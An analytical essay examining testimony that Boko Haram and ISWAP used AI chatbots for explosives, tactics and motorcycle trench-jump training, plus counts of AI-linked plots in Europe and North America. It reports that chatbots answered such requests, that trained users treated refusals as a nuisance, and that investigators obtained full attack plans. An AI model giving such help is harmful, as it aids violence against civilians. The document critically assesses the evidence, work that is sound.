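The former fighter who told Juelich that trial and error can kill was comparing a chatbot with experimenting unaided. That comparison probably overstates the chatbot's value, because the group also had experienced bomb-makers and foreign instructors. If one of them could have given the same answer, the chatbot saved time or travel rather than a life, though that is still useful to a hunted organisation.

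Checking the fighter's claim directly would require comparing the group's accidents per attempt before and after it took up chatbots. Nobody seems to have such figures for Boko Haram, and even the Provisional IRA's far better records leave its accident rate uncertain.

Juelich's interviewees also described false answers and fatal experiments, which contradicts the fighter's account. The interviews are also biased toward survivors. Suppose ten people follow a chatbot's advice on something dangerous and three of them die. The seven survivors can all honestly tell a researcher that the advice worked for them. Comrades told Juelich about some of the deaths, but they may not know what the dead person had asked the chatbot.

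The claim is easier to believe if it is limited to accidents that happen because a person does not know a fact, since a correct answer would prevent those. The death of the volunteer in England in 1974 for lack of "elementary knowledge" of a revolver was probably one. We do not know how many of Boko Haram's accidents were like this.

### Twenty fighters in place of 200

A former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men into an attack because it had plenty of them, and that 60 were killed. "With the help of AI," the fighter said, the group learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. HSToday quotes the same person as saying that members had learned more about coordinated attacks by smaller units.

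This is the study's clearest account of a chatbot helping a group interpret its own experience. But weak forces have long fought in small units, and so much has been written about the tactic that a chatbot could easily have recommended it. Losing 60 men in one attack might have taught commanders the same lesson without a chatbot. The chatbot may have helped them learn it faster, or given a junior officer an argument to put to a senior one without seeming afraid.

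The numbers do not show how much the tactic improved. The force of 200 lost 30 per cent of its fighters. If a force of 20 lost the same share, six men would die instead of 60, and the group would feel that it had become far better at fighting even though each man's risk had not changed. To judge the new tactic, we would need to know how many of the 20 usually came back and what they achieved compared with the 200.

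A group can also learn something and fail to apply it. In August 2026 the Nigerian military said it had repelled a night attack by ISWAP from two directions on a base in Borno. Xinhua's *Scores of suspected terrorists killed in gunfight with Nigerian troops in Borno* (2026) reports that the troops had used surveillance systems to detect the attackers in advance. The military has good reason to exaggerate enemy losses. But if scores of fighters really died, ISWAP must have sent far more than 20, even if it split them into smaller units. The army had also been adapting, as the Red Queen account of insurgency would predict, and a chatbot's tactical advice loses value when the other side changes its tactics.

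### Eighteen deaths in training

The motorcycle episode is the best documented of the three, and the chatbot's contribution is unusually easy to separate from everything else. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases, and ISWAP fighters who rode up to the trenches were being killed there. Some members had seen a film in which a motorcycle jumped a gap, and they asked a chatbot how to do the same.

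Ingram tells the story as a success. The chatbot gave the commander a series of steps, mechanics adapted the motorcycles, and riders practised on trenches they had dug until they could clear them, after which the group took the base. eNCA reported that one former member told Juelich that after repeated practice, "the next time we attacked, we could jump".

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died during the training and eight made the jump. If nobody else took part, about seven in ten of the trainees died. The rate was lower if others were injured or dropped out.

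Polanyi's cyclist could memorise the formula for keeping balance and still fall off, and the riders had the same problem at much higher speed. The film gave them the idea, and the chatbot supplied whatever could be put into words. The jump still required somatic tacit knowledge, which they had to learn with their bodies, and learning it was about as hard on them as it would have been before chatbots existed.

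The testimony doesn't show whether the chatbot raised or lowered the number of deaths. Without its advice, the group might have tried to copy the film anyway and lost even more riders, or it might have given up the idea as absurd. In the second case, the chatbot's confident instructions led to 18 deaths and gave ISWAP a way into the base. A competent riding instructor beside the trench would probably have changed the exercise after the first few deaths. The chatbot could not do that because it received reports of them only through a commander.

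An organisation can absorb losses like these, but a lone rider facing the same odds would most likely be dead. ISWAP lost 18 members and ended up with eight who could do something new, and its commanders may have thought that was worth it. Those eight can now show others, so the next riders may have an experienced person to learn from, which the first riders lacked.

### What the testimony cannot settle

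Juelich does not measure how much chatbots improved Boko Haram's abilities or claim that they made any otherwise impossible attack possible. ASIS International quotes the report as saying that several AI improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could, such as drone attacks on several sites at once. The article presents this passage as being about how gains in recruitment, intelligence and supply can reinforce one another. No published testimony describes Boko Haram carrying out such an attack because of a chatbot.

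The interviewees may also have credited chatbots with changes that had other causes. The trainers who brought the chatbots had links to Islamic State's wider network and may well have talked about weapons and tactics too. If the group improved after such a visit, members would naturally remember the chatbots, which were new and impressive. Ingram thinks the study is important but points out that it relies on testimony nobody has checked against server logs.

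Outside observers, on the other hand, had seen too little of what militants were doing with AI. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted a former CIA agent who said militants still regarded the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational", but Juelich had already interviewed people who described such uses in 2023 and 2024. Assessments like the agent's were poor evidence that militants were not using AI in these ways, though Juelich's interviews do not prove that these uses made much difference.

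Vision of Humanity, which the Institute for Economics and Peace runs, reports that ISWAP's recorded attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, and that the 2025 attacks killed 384 people. The increase came after the group had begun to use chatbots, but the timing alone does not show that chatbots contributed to it.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, though. The interviewees mostly described chatbots helping the group up to 2024, a year with only 20 recorded attacks. The effect may have been delayed while the practice spread, since training continued into 2025. But as with the gaps between attacks that Clauset and Gleditsch studied, a rise in frequency can come as easily from more fighters as from better ones. Vision of Humanity points to poverty, missing public services and abuses by the security forces as a steady source of recruits. Some of the rise may also reflect better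 attribution, if the database's compilers could name the responsible faction more often in 2025. The 2025 attacks killed about four people each on average, which doesn't clearly show that the group became much deadlier per attack.

### The companies' reply

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that its systems are designed to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence. It can also close accounts and work with the police. Anthropic described automated safeguards and teams that look for dangerous users, and said that "no single company can counter these threats alone". According to ASIS International, the companies told the New York Times on the day the study came out that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, the year that most of the testimony covers.

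They may well be right. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would work on current systems, so her study is not evidence against them. It does show that safeguards in 2023 and 2024 did not reliably stop trained users. Former members regarded refusals as a manageable nuisance.

ASIS International doubts the improvement for several reasons, some stronger than others. One is a Future of Life Institute study which found that companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025, but a company can weaken its promises and still train a model that refuses more often. Another is Tech Against Terrorism's finding that models fully refused only 57 per cent of its requests. That average covers 27 models from many developers, and according to Ingram, Anthropic's Claude was among the safest, so a company can be right about its own product even if the average is poor. The GAO's findings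 are harder for the companies to answer, because its investigators got complete plans from four leading chatbots in 2026.

Boko Haram used at least six chatbots, so stronger safeguards on one may have led members to switch to another. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner.

Better refusals would not block every kind of help described in the testimony. No sensible safeguard would stop a chatbot from explaining how motorcycles jump, and Juelich told AFP that such requests are not necessarily nefarious. The same is true of most questions about engines or logistics. Newer models would also answer these harmless questions better than the models of 2024 did. The companies' improvements may therefore have made chatbots less useful to the group for explosives but more useful for nearly everything else.

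### Plots in Europe and North America

Boko Haram is a large insurgency with territory to practise in. But most recorded cases in rich countries involve individuals or small cells, and the evidence about them comes from the police. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, starts with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August. Police suspected the teenager of planning a school attack and alleged that AI had played a part in the potential planning. They have released few details.

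ICCT says it identified "at least eleven" plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, and then analyses twelve that had support from chatbots. The figures need not conflict, because eleven is a minimum for a set period and the twelfth case could be an earlier plot or one that came to light while the researchers were writing. A difference of one case does not change what can be concluded from so few.

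Tech Against Terrorism's tracker is larger than ICCT's count, mostly because their scopes differ. By July 2026 the tracker held more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Ingram. Unlike ICCT's count, it is not limited to two continents, and it covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so it includes attackers with no political cause. ICCT looked for plots in which AI played an operational part and left out the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

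Both collections are consistent with Broekaert and Webber's December 2025 report in Militant Wire that plots using AI for research and preparation had risen notably that year. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* lists the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland among the places where AI had played a part in attacks or foiled plots. According to Small Wars Journal, the plotters used it to learn faster, to picture how an attack might go and to get step-by-step guidance.

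Known plots involving chatbots are still few compared with all attacks. Europol counted 45 attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled, and six people were killed (Cook 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). ICCT's eleven plots did not all take place in the EU that year, but even if they had, they would equal less than a quarter of Europol's total. The share of attackers who consulted a chatbot could be higher, because police do not always search for chatbot use or announce it.

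*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, in which security services described a persistent threat that was broadly stable compared with the year before. This offers limited reassurance because the services published most of the reports in 2025, so the reports must largely describe 2024, before most of the plots that ICCT counted.

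### Whether the chatbot changed the outcome

Prosecutors and journalists may cite a chatbot conversation that police found on a plotter's phone even if it had no effect on the attack. The conversation shows that the plotter asked the chatbot something, but not whether the answer was correct, whether the plotter followed it, or whether a search engine would have worked just as well.

The growth of these collections is also hard to interpret, because plotters take up chatbots as other people do. A hypothetical country has 100 plots every year, of which 20 kill someone. In the first year, 10 per cent of plotters consult a chatbot, and a few years later 40 per cent do. Even if chatbots make no difference, an accurate tracker will go from 10 cases to 40. The number of deadly attacks linked to AI will rise from two to eight, while the total number of deadly attacks stays at 20.

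Comparing success rates would be better, but a dozen plots are too few. Suppose half of all plots succeed without a chatbot, which is roughly the European rate for the attacks that Europol counts. Twelve plots would then produce six successes on average, and luck alone would produce eight or more about one time in five. If chatbots raised the success rate to two in three, the average would be eight, a result that chance could also explain. Plotters who consult a chatbot may also differ from those who do not. They may be better organised, or they may have nobody else to ask.

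Even in a deadly attack, it can be hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the Delhi car bombing of November 2025. The cell allegedly also had help from an engineer and YouTube, and it may have needed all three sources or only one.
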